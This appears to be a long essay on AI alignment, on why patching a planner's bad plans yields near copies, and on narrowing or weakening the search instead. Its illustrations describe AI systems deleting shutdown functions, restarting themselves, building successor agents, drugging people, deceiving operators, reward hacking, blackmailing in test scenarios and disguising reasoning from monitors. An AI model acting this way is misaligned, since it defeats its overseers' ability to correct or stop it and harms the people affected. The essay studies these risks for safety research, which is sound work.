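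The gain is also less certain than it may look in the table. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may have learned only to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think this less likely with people who look for unusual ideas for a living. And since the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly, we cannot infer from the results how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb.

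Chess is also an easy case because its players know every rule and can always test a doubtful plan on the board. The medieval householder had difficulty because he did not know the rules.

### Proofs that people accept before they understand them

Mathematicians can check some results without following the proof. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, using a program called a proof assistant, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step obeys the rules of logic. The best-known proof assistant today is Lean.

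Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, turned to Lean because he did not fully trust a proof of his own. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that it had so many parts that it was hard to know how changing one would affect the others. Johan Commelin led a team that translated the proof into Lean and found that it needed only minor corrections. According to the Lean website (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

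This gap between checking and understanding became much wider in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge steered the search and, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed it the next day. Four days later, nobody had produced a complete explanation for human readers, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

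On the day the Lean community confirmed the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person in the ordinary way. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Mathematicians therefore had better grounds for trusting the Lean-confirmed proof, which they could not read, than the readable draft.

If a plan comes with such a proof, people do not need to see for themselves that it works, but they do need to know what has been proved. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed shortly before: does the code compile, does it prove the theorem it states, does it exploit a bug in the kernel, and does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one? Computers can do most of the work of answering the first three, but the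 last requires a person who understands both statements.

For the Riemann hypothesis this was manageable, because the statement is short, mathematicians agree on what it means, and Lean's shared library already contained a formal version. Real-world plans seldom have a goal that is so easy to state formally. For ordinary software, writing down exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing the program. If the family asked for proof that the floor will be clear, the robot could give a valid proof for a plan that throws every toy out of the window. A proof about a physical plan also needs premises about how the world behaves, and the householder could not have judged a proof that assumed the laws of refrigeration.

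A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined a still harder case, in which an AI offers a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for you according to your long-term values. A computer could check every step, but the proof would have to start from a formal description of your values, and you probably don't understand your values well enough to tell a correct description from a subtly wrong one.

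### Whether some ideas are closed to human minds

In the examples so far, an explanation could help, at least in principle. The householder could have learned thermodynamics, and mathematicians expect to understand the Riemann proof eventually. Arbital raises the question of whether a superintelligence might have plans that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

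The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that the human mind has such limits. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. His example was the property of the brain that produces consciousness. Looking inward shows us only our experiences, and examining a brain shows us only its cells and electrical activity. McGinn thought reasoning from either kind of observation would only lead to more concepts of the same kind. He believed the property was natural and that other minds might find it simple.

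The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He reasons from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If an alien or a machine understands something we don't because it thinks faster or remembers more, he says, we can make up the difference with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. He thinks anyone who claims that no amount of speed or memory would help is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. Chimpanzees' limits don't change his view, because he thinks humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not.

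McGinn's case rests on one problem that people have not solved, and philosophers have drawn the wrong conclusion from such evidence before. In 1835, Auguste Comte declared that we would never know what the stars are made of, and within about thirty years astronomers were working it out from their light. Deutsch's argument may also prove less than he wants. A person with enough paper could carry out every calculation of a mind that understands something, but Arbital regards this as understanding only in a trivial sense. Somebody who checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof by hand would know that the hypothesis is true but might have no idea why.

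Even if Deutsch is right, people who review plans have limited time. Reading a written version of the Riemann proof at fifty pages a day would take nearly fourteen years. If a plan took that long to understand, a reviewer could not understand it in time to decide this week whether to approve it.

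## The argument that forbidding one plan leads to a similar one

If a family rejects one of the robot's plans and the robot searches again for the highest-scoring option, its next proposal will probably be much like the one they rejected.

Whatever made the rejected plan score well usually makes similar plans score well too. The camera can't see under the sofa, under the rug or behind the curtains. Suppose the robot's score also drops slightly for every minute it spends, so that the sofa plan scores 98, the rug 97, the curtains 95 and the toy box, which takes longest, 90. If the family bans the sofa plan, the robot will choose the rug.

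Banning a plan doesn't always lead to a similar one. If the toy box had scored 97.5, the robot would have chosen it after the first patch, and no more patches would have been needed. A planner switches to a near copy only if the patch doesn't rule it out and it still outscores the best acceptable plan. Whether patching works therefore depends largely on how many such copies exist and how well people can describe them in advance.

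### Three preconditions

According to Arbital, near copies of a forbidden plan should keep appearing when three conditions hold together. First, the system must choose plans by their consequences, or by some other search in which whatever favoured one plan also favours similar plans. A robot that only replays a recorded routine doesn't meet this condition. If the family deletes the step in which the robot pushes toys under the sofa, it will leave those toys on the floor, because it isn't looking for another way to lower the count.

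The domain must also be rich enough that people can't be sure they have described all of a plan's relevant neighbours. Tic-tac-toe on paper is too simple for that. If the designers forbid a program to play in the centre, which lies on four of the eight winning lines, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that no other square lies on as many. Each corner lies on three and each edge square on two.

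Finally, the argument applies only if the designers can't fully specify what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but the rules state exactly which positions count as a win, so programmers don't need an endless series of patches to define good play. Arbital's hypothetical example is an early chess program that kept moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board, and that might have responded to a ban by moving it to the left-hand edge. A better search for checkmate would cure both habits, whereas the family's robot would only get better at hiding toys if its search for a low toy count improved.

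Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the entry that maximising a goal while ruling out some bad solutions with an improvised penalty seemed "totally doomed", and that he expected most reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky replied that they might disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. Christiano had proposed systems that choose whatever a person would approve of, and Yudkowsky bet that these would maximise too, once somebody spelled out the design. He offered to state in the entry that the problem depends on such maximising and on values that nobody can write down exactly.

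Christiano was right that the argument doesn't apply to every design, but his comment looks less accurate as a forecast of what developers would do. Developers have kept adding penalties and blocks to systems trained on imperfect scores, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes agents that looked for workarounds when one approach was blocked.

### The happiness example

Arbital's main illustration is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined as certain states of human brains. The story generously assumes that the programmers succeed in giving the AI this goal, that they see its plans before it acts on them, and that until near the end it doesn't stop them from editing it.

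At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power. It now understands the world better, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. The AI gets slightly cleverer and plans to give people cocaine instead. The programmers extend the penalty to the other prohibited drugs, and the AI thinks about developing a new one that isn't on the list.

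The programmers then stop listing individual drugs and ban the AI from forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug. The AI plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the ban to machines in general, the AI plans to pay people to do it. They ban giving anyone such drugs against their will, whoever does it, and adjust the wording so that the AI won't try to close the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They ban that too, and the AI goes back to the garbage.

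The AI keeps getting smarter until it can stop anyone from editing it. It then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, and look after their twitching bodies so that they stay happy.

In round i, the patch rules out the AI's highest-scoring plan xᵢ by subtracting a penalty Pᵢ, which makes the new score Uᵢ₊₁(x) = Uᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(x). The best plan under this score looks acceptable. The plan space then grows to include a plan xᵢ₊₁ that resembles xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

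Each patch in the story blocks the plans the AI can think of at the time. The problem returns when the AI becomes able to think of more plans, so a quiet period after a patch is weak evidence about what will happen after the next upgrade. The programmers aren't especially foolish, since their categories get broader as they go. But they keep describing the ways of drugging people that they have seen or can imagine, and their patches don't change the AI's reason for wanting to drug people.

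The story illustrates the argument's prediction but can't confirm it, because the AI's moves are all invented. The only real cases in the entry are people who respond to a new law with conduct that barely complies. Arbital also accepts that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely and never deceived them, but it advises against relying on this.

### How many patches would be enough

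The outcome of repeated patching depends on how many harmful plans outscore the best acceptable one and what share of them each patch removes. Suppose there are 1,000 such plans and each patch removes 60% of those that remain. After n patches, 1,000 × 0.4ⁿ are left, which is fewer than one after eight patches.

Now suppose each patch removes half as large a share of the remaining harmful plans as the one before, so the shares are 60%, 30%, 15% and so on. This could happen if the programmers describe the most obvious group of plans first, leaving odder and odder ones, or if they block the wording of a trick but not its mechanism, as *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found with many patches in simulated societies. The share that survives is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × …, which never falls below about 0.204, so about 200 harmful plans stay available however many patches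 the programmers add.

| Patches added | Plans left if each removes 60% | Plans left if coverage halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 160 | 280 |
| 3 | 64 | 238 |
| 4 | 26 | 220 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 205 |

Even with constant coverage, eight patches give less safety than the 0.7 in the table might lead a reader to think. That figure is the average number of harmful plans left, and a system that takes the highest-scoring plan can do harm if even one remains. If each plan's chance of slipping through is independent of the others', there is a 48% chance that at least one of the 1,000 is left after eight patches. Bringing that chance below 1% would take thirteen patches.

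Then the search widens tenfold, and 10,000 harmful plans outscore the best acceptable one. If the eight existing patches cover the new plans as well as they covered the old ones, about seven harmful plans are left with constant coverage and about 2,000 with halving coverage. Three more patches that each remove 60% would deal with the seven. But the programmers wrote their patches for plans they had seen or imagined, so the patches may cover none of the 9,000 new plans. In that case, the programmers will need ten more patches even if each one removes 60%.

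The result also depends on how many harmful plans are available. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the worry is most serious when an AI could take over the world in so many ways that ruling out all those that involve lying would still leave plenty. He points out that the argument then applies even to an AI that follows human moral rules exactly as people mean them, since it would look for an honest and permissible way to take over. If an AI had only five harmful plans, people might manage to forbid them all.

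### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes a problem as patch-resistant when someone thinks most simple or naive solutions will fail to resolve it and will just make it reappear somewhere else, though it may still have a solution. Calling a problem patch-resistant expresses that judgement but adds no evidence that patches will fail.

Arbital traces most supposed cases to one of two causes. One is that the unwanted behaviour helps with almost any goal, as avoiding shutdown does. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes the function once it can modify itself. The programmers subtract a million points for deleting or disabling the function, so the AI adds code to restart itself after each shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so it builds a second agent to pursue its goals while it is off. After each patch, the AI will still achieve more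 of its goals if something keeps working towards them.

In other cases, the designers want something complicated but specify something simple. An AI that tries to increase smiling might propose pinning people's lips into a smile. If the programmers change the goal to the brain states that usually cause smiles, it proposes giving people heroin, and a few corrections later it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world. The best plan for a simple goal is rarely the best for a complicated one, so each correction makes a different strange plan score highest.

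Removing one cause might not remove the other. A system that had learned everything people value would no longer pin anyone's lips, but it might still resist shutdown because it could do more good if it kept running.

Arbital also gives a precedent from the history of AI. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm, so if you hear the alarm, you should suspect a burglar unless you learn that there has just been an earthquake. Early AI researchers tried to express this in logic, where adding a fact doesn't normally cancel a conclusion. They devised increasingly intricate systems of rules and exceptions, but new cases kept requiring more. Bayesian networks, which record what causes what and how probable each event is, give the right answer without a list of exceptions. The earthquake explains the alarm, so a burglar becomes less likely.

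In that case the patching ended once researchers found a structure that suited the problem. Arbital doubts that human values have such a compact structure, because they involve many independent choices, and getting one right doesn't settle the others. If that is correct, designers can't expect to find an equivalent of Bayesian networks for human values. Arbital favors whitelists over blacklists. But the burglar alarm example also shows that a long run of failed patches may be due more to the methods people are using than to the problem itself.

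### Why one instruction sounds like enough

A machine that doesn't share human values may not understand the instruction "do X, but not a weird bad X". Arbital illustrates the difficulty with the word "poisonous", which is a single idea to people but covers an extremely irregular set of molecules. Describing that set exactly would require a great deal of biology. "Weird" and "bad" are also short words for irregular sets of plans. Parents who ask a babysitter to keep the children happy don't have to rule out heroin, because the babysitter already shares most of their values and only needs to know which ones they mean.

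Arbital accepts that the short instruction would work for a system that had all the relevant values, but argues that a few patches, or a set of examples labelled "not the kind of X we mean", are unlikely to supply those values.

Language models have made this claim harder to assess. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that GPT-4 already came close to specifying human values, because it could sensibly answer whether an outcome was good. It also includes a reply from MIRI's researchers, who say that an AI can understand human values without caring about them, and that getting it to care was always the hard part.

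Developers could still use the understanding, for example by having a language model reject another system's bad plans. Carlsmith gives a reason to think such a filter could be useful even if it is imperfect. Sorting unfamiliar pictures into cats and other things requires a less exact idea of a cat than producing the most catlike picture possible, because the second task searches for the most extreme case that fits the idea. Rejecting bad plans is more like sorting. But a system that searches for the highest-scoring plan the filter will pass will tend to find the filter's mistakes, just as the boy who cared only about his mother's ratings found the mistakes in her ratings.

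### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested that a system could learn broader rules from its patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after each new patch it breaks a vase of another colour. The robot could instead infer from these patches that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong pointed out that even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any room or light. He hoped that with enough patches a system could infer quite different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

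The vases are a favourable case because the rule people want, "don't break vases", is also the simplest one, shorter than a list of colours. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be to get the button pressed. Armstrong himself asked whether a system could learn from patches without simply learning to manipulate the person who writes them.

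Examples may also fit several rules. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) notes that a person might prefer one of two answers for any of several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. In a similar demonstration, researchers at Anthropic trained one model on documents that explained its cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both on the same examples of cheese preferences. Each model extended the examples to new cases according to the value described in its documents. Two systems could therefore learn different rules from identical patches.

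In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an approach close to Armstrong's on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model. In fictional scenarios that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

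They also tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios with reasons, although the conversations looked much less like the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of a test, by contrast, can improve the result on that test without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. These are one company's tests of its own models in invented situations. They support Armstrong's hope that a system can learn a general restriction, but the model learned much less from examples without reasons.

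Penalties given without reasons can also affect a model's behaviour on tasks outside its training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers penalised a small language model whenever they detected it cheating during training. Larger penalties reduced its cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems outside that training, and from 14% to 3% on another.

Such a lesson seems to carry over better between similar kinds of cheating. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured whether a detector trained on one kind of cheating could recognise another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Detectors scored 0.75 to 0.77 when transferred between flattering the user and padding answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferred between either of these and cheating on code. Training a model not to cheat in one way carried over to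 the others in the same pattern.

A learned rule should catch the plans most like the forbidden one, but it is more likely to miss a plan that gets the same result by unfamiliar means. In the happiness story, a system that had learned from the ban on heroin would probably rule out cocaine, but it might not rule out altering people's brains.

Another problem is that people patch only the violations they notice. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that penalties in training therefore can't distinguish a system that never breaks a rule from one that breaks it only when nobody will notice, because the two behave identically wherever a violation would be penalised. Where people miss violations, the second system gets more reward, so training favours it. Despite this incentive, a system could still learn never to break the rule, because that is simpler. But the more violations developers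 overlook, the stronger the pressure to learn to break the rule when nobody will notice.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) model learning from a sample of requirements mathematically. They represent what people want as a large population of requirements, each with a way to measure loss, a range of situations and a limit τ on the acceptable average loss. If a system's average loss on a requirement is r, its violation is (r − τ)² when r is above τ and zero otherwise. They ask how much larger the average violation is across the whole population than on the requirements used in training.

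Their simplest method estimates that gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by drawing 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² new requirements and testing each on 1/ε examples, rounding both numbers up. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to 3,506 new requirements with ten examples each, plus the same amount of testing on the old ones. These numbers don't depend on how complicated the system is. But the method assumes that the testers draw new requirements independently from the same population the system will face.

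A strong planner can break this assumption. As its options grow, it may face kinds of requirements that nobody sampled. It also searches for plans rather than drawing them at random. Suppose a learned rule wrongly permits one harmful plan in 10,000. The rule would do very well on a random test, but a planner that searched a million harmful plans would have about a hundred permitted ones to choose from. Armstrong's method should therefore work best when the new options resemble the old ones, people notice most violations, and the system isn't searching hard for plans that its learned rule misjudges.

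Learning also leaves some chance of a violation. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent that learns from experience whether people reward a task in a given situation. If they never do, the probability that the agent will still do the task there after n experiences is α/(α + β + n), where α and β describe its starting inclinations. With α = β = 1, the probability is 1% after 98 experiences, and it never reaches zero. A ban built into the agent would never fail in that situation, but if the ban were a mistake, the agent could not find out. The remaining risk from learning is a reason to keep some fixed bans alongside what a system has learned, at least where one violation would be disastrous.

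### From banned actions to banned thoughts

Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) extends the argument from what a system does to how it thinks. Some researchers at large AI companies had suggested to him that developers could simply train an AI not to be deceptive. Soares argues that the problem would remain even if training made the AI drop any line of thought that leads towards deceiving its operators. If deception would help the AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a good general reasoner has many ways of discovering and using such facts.

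Simplifying a problem and looking at it from a new angle are useful habits in almost any kind of work, and neither is deceptive. Soares worries that a system could combine such habits in a new way and arrive at a plan with the benefits of deception, without having any of the thoughts its training blocks. Developers couldn't prevent this by training the habits away, because the system needs them to reason well. Soares illustrates this with an invented story, which he calls fanciful and unlikely, and says deception is only one example of the problem.

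Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the nearest way round the blocked thoughts would be as elaborate as the one in the story instead of far more mundane. Soares agreed that this was a fair question. So the nearest unblocked strategy may be hard to identify even in an imaginary system, since the plan most like the forbidden one need not be the easiest to find. Rogero notes a simpler way to fail, in which developers penalise bad reasoning in a model's written notes and the model may disguise the reasoning and continue to cheat.

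Soares sees at least two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could ensure that deceiving the operators wouldn't actually help the system achieve any of its goals. Or they could ensure that the system never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals the advantage of deception. He thinks most people who expect honesty to be easy to train are relying on the second approach, and that it requires a much deeper understanding of the system's mind than they suppose.

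He also thinks that success with early systems would be little evidence that the training will last, because those systems can't yet recombine ideas so freely. This makes the claim hard to test before it matters. Carlsmith complains more generally that people who worry about alignment often treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. A fairer test would be to widen a trained system's options in stages and record whether its old restrictions still hold.

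## The case for narrowing the plans or searching less hard

However many patches the family adds, their robot still searches for the permitted plan that leaves the fewest toys in view. Its designers could instead change the search. They could narrow it, so that the robot considers or carries out only certain kinds of plan, or weaken it, so that the robot can still consider any plan but doesn't try to find the highest-scoring one.

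### Allowing only familiar plans

A whitelist is one way to narrow a search. A list of exact movements would be too rigid for a robot that has to deal with toys it has never seen, so the robot must generalise from plans the family has approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses a guessing game to show how this can go wrong. In the game, 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a rule and 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule is "odd numbers", but that also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are nothing like the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits nine numbers, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" admits seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still but can never admit anything new. A conservative concept is a compromise, a fairly simple rule that admits as few cases as possible.

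The same entry, reposted as *Conservative concept*, gives the example of a machine that has seen five burritos and five other things and has to make a sixth burrito. The simplest rule that separates the two groups won't exclude poison unless one of the other things was a poisoned burrito. Even then, the machine might not learn to avoid ricin from an example with botulinum toxin, or radioactive iodine from examples of both. A conservative rule would stay close to the five good burritos, which happen not to be poisonous, so the designers wouldn't have to think of every poison. The rule would have to describe the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

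A planner can also be conservative about its methods. If asked to make a burrito, it would buy the ingredients and cook them, even if it could build a nanomachine to assemble the burrito. If the unusual method had an important advantage, the planner could flag that step and ask a person to check it.

But familiar plans are not always good ones. The entry's example of a conservative way to make people smile is to give them existing drugs, such as heroin, instead of inventing new ones. The entry also warns that a strong search for the best plan within the boundary may find any dangerous plans the boundary lets in.

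### Restricting what a system thinks about or produces

Designers can also limit where a system looks for plans, as Yudkowsky recommends in his minimality principle. For example, a robot might be limited to ways of lifting and storing toys. If it couldn't find room for a new rocking horse, it would have to ask before using its other knowledge. This works only if the designers can tell when a search leaves its domain. That is easy in a chess program that represents only chess, but harder in a language model, which learns about chess, people and credit cards in the same network.

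Another option is to restrict the planner's output. In a 2021 online debate with Yudkowsky about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a planner that gives people only a short, general description of each plan. He hoped this would leave less room for details that manipulate whoever carries out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program of this kind that just prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. He thought the danger came from how much a system has to work out to find a useful plan, however briefly it describes that plan.

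K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wanted to limit the task each AI system performs. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that highly capable AI could take the form of many separate services instead of one agent with its own long-term goals. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources and time.

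Drexler's example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. Deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry could improve the translation. But Drexler argued that a system trained for both quality and efficiency would spend its computing power only on translating. A service could therefore know a great deal about the world without making plans to change it.

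### Answering questions without pursuing goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so designers can reduce the danger by limiting any one of them. A self-driving car, for example, has goals, but its intelligence and actions can both be limited to driving. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, has broad intelligence but no goals, and it can only state probabilities.

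Scientist AI has two parts. The first generates theories that might explain the available data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to those with short descriptions. The second part answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories. For a question X and a possible answer Y, it estimates

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data),

where the sum runs over every theory T. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one predicts that a plan will certainly injure a child while the other predicts that it won't. The answer is then 50%. Ordinary training might have led a network to settle on one theory and be certain of it.

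Under this formula, every question has a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose its answers for their effect on people. A real network would only approximate the formula, and Bengio and colleagues leave the resulting errors as a problem for further research. They also worry about forecasts that change the outcome they predict, such as one that swings an election. To avoid this, they propose asking what would happen if the system didn't exist.

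Scientist AI could also check plans from other systems. An ordinary agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was below a set limit. Because this checker too averages over interpretations of its instructions, it could stop a plan that is dangerous under one plausible reading of a rule and harmless under another, which is the kind of plan a planner that exploits loopholes would look for.

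### Requiring a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter check with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

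The robot's specification might require that nothing heavy fall within a metre of a person. The world model would cover the robot's arm, the toys and how fast children can run. If the robot proposed hoisting the toys to the ceiling in a net, the verifier would reject the plan unless it could prove the net would hold.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of it. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

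Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain bugs, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so such a proof doesn't address the other 80%.

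Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are even harder to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would mean simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A reader replied that some proposals are much more modest, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is more achievable, but it relies on a blacklist, so someone could still use the machine to make a similar pathogen that isn't on the list.

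In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the three components only shift the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model can make cautious predictions instead of exact ones. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting what the temperature will be. A monitor can also compare the predictions with events and switch to a simpler backup system when they diverge. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup can recover from anything the main system does over the next few steps.

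Checking a plan's results against predictions should work well when errors show up quickly and people can reverse them. A robot that drops a toy unexpectedly can stop moving. But a monitor that checked early refrigerators against the chemists' predictions would have given no warning about the ozone layer.

### Searching less hard

Weakening the search doesn't require a boundary around the permitted plans. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI asked to paint one car pink. It should paint the car and stop. The designers might try to achieve this by giving it a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that it gains nothing from painting a second car.

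That isn't enough, because the AI can never be completely certain of success. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car has a higher expected score than one with a probability of 0.999. The AI would therefore prefer to paint every car in the world, or turn all available matter into pink cars, if doing so made success even slightly more likely.

The designers could instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. This is called satisficing. It allows the AI to stop after one car, but it doesn't rule out the extreme plans, which also pass the 95% test. It also doesn't rule out building a second AI that searches for the highest score, which might be an easy way to get the car painted. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes SatisfIA, a project to develop related agents whose goals are constraints to satisfy rather than scores to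 maximise.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a quantilizer, which limits how far the search can favour unusual plans. It starts from a source of plans that people have some reason to trust. It ranks those plans by score, keeps a top fraction such as the best 1%, and picks one at random. A plan that is very rare in the source is therefore still fairly unlikely to be picked. *Explained simply: quantilizers* suggests getting the plans by asking many people to do the task and training an AI to imitate them.

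A quantilizer gives up some ability, because it usually passes over the best plan it has and may never consider one that people wouldn't use. The smaller the fraction of plans its designers keep, the better the results and the greater the risk. If they keep every plan, the system imitates its source. Arbital points out that a quantilizer may also fall short when any good outcome would be very unusual, such as finding a design for an air conditioner in the tenth century.

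### The same floor, three robots

Suppose three robots use the same camera and the same scores as before: 98 for pushing the toys under the sofa, 97 for the rug, 95 for the curtains and 90 for the toy box. The first robot has patches against the sofa, the rug and the curtains. The second may only put toys in the toy box or on the shelf. The third has recordings of 1,000 occasions when people tidied the room, and copies one picked at random from the top-scoring tenth. In 20 of the recordings, someone pushed the toys under the sofa. In the rest, people put the toys away properly and scored 90 or less.

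The family then gives each robot a longer arm. Each robot can now put the toys on top of the bookcase, where the camera can't see them, and this plan scores 96.

| Robot | With the short arm | With the longer arm |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | Toy box | Top of the bookcase |
| Narrowed | Toy box | Toy box |
| Weakened | Puts toys away (80%) or under the sofa (20%) | The same |

The third robot does badly because hiding toys under the sofa is fairly common among people and scores higher than anything else in the recordings. All 20 recordings of it are therefore in the top 100. The robot would use the sofa 4% of the time if it imitated the top half of the recordings, and 2% if it imitated all of them without ranking. But either way, it would also copy more of the people who were slow or left toys lying around.

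Weakening is more useful against plans that are terrible and rare. Suppose a software upgrade lets the robots work out that a loud noise would frighten the children out of the room, and this plan scores 99. The patched robot will do it every day until somebody forbids it. If the third robot's imitation of people gives this plan a one-in-a-million chance, keeping the top tenth can raise that to at most one in 100,000. If the robot tidied up every day, it would have at most about a 0.4% chance of doing this at least once in a year.

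If the limit on its plans works as intended, the second robot will never frighten the children. But the robot has to recognise a toy box. If it has learned that any open container counts, and dropping toys in the kitchen bin is quicker and scores 93, it will put them in the bin every time. It searches as hard as the patched robot, only among fewer plans, so one mistake in the boundary can be enough to produce a bad plan. A good boundary removes bad plans altogether, while searching less hard only makes them less likely.

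The family could combine the two approaches. If they noticed and deleted 18 of the 20 sofa recordings, the third robot would use the sofa about 2% of the time, even when picking from the top tenth. Arbital similarly recommends combining mild optimisation with other limits, because a system that doesn't search very hard is less likely to find the flaws in a limit that is almost right.

### Whether a narrow system could do enough

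Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. He meant that people make AI safer by making it weaker, and then have to explain what the weaker system is for. He wanted it to perform a pivotal act to save the world. He said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem could do that, building a narrow theorem prover would immediately become the obvious research to pursue, but he knew of no such theorem.

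Ngo expected AI with more limited abilities to create wealth, advance science and help with alignment research. He also suggested that it could help countries monitor each other's AI projects, or produce strong enough evidence of danger to persuade leaders to slow down. If such contributions are enough, a system doesn't have to save the world on its own. Yudkowsky's objection is strong if you accept that we face the emergency he describes, but it doesn't give the family a reason to want a more dangerous robot.

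The Riemann proof shows that a restricted output can be extremely valuable, since mathematicians could rely on a computer to check it. It is weaker evidence for restricting the system itself, because a general-purpose model working with a mathematician produced the proof.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a powerful system would stay narrow. He argued that if you train an AI to drive only red cars, what it learns will also work for blue ones. In the same way, evolution selected our ancestors for things like making handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants.

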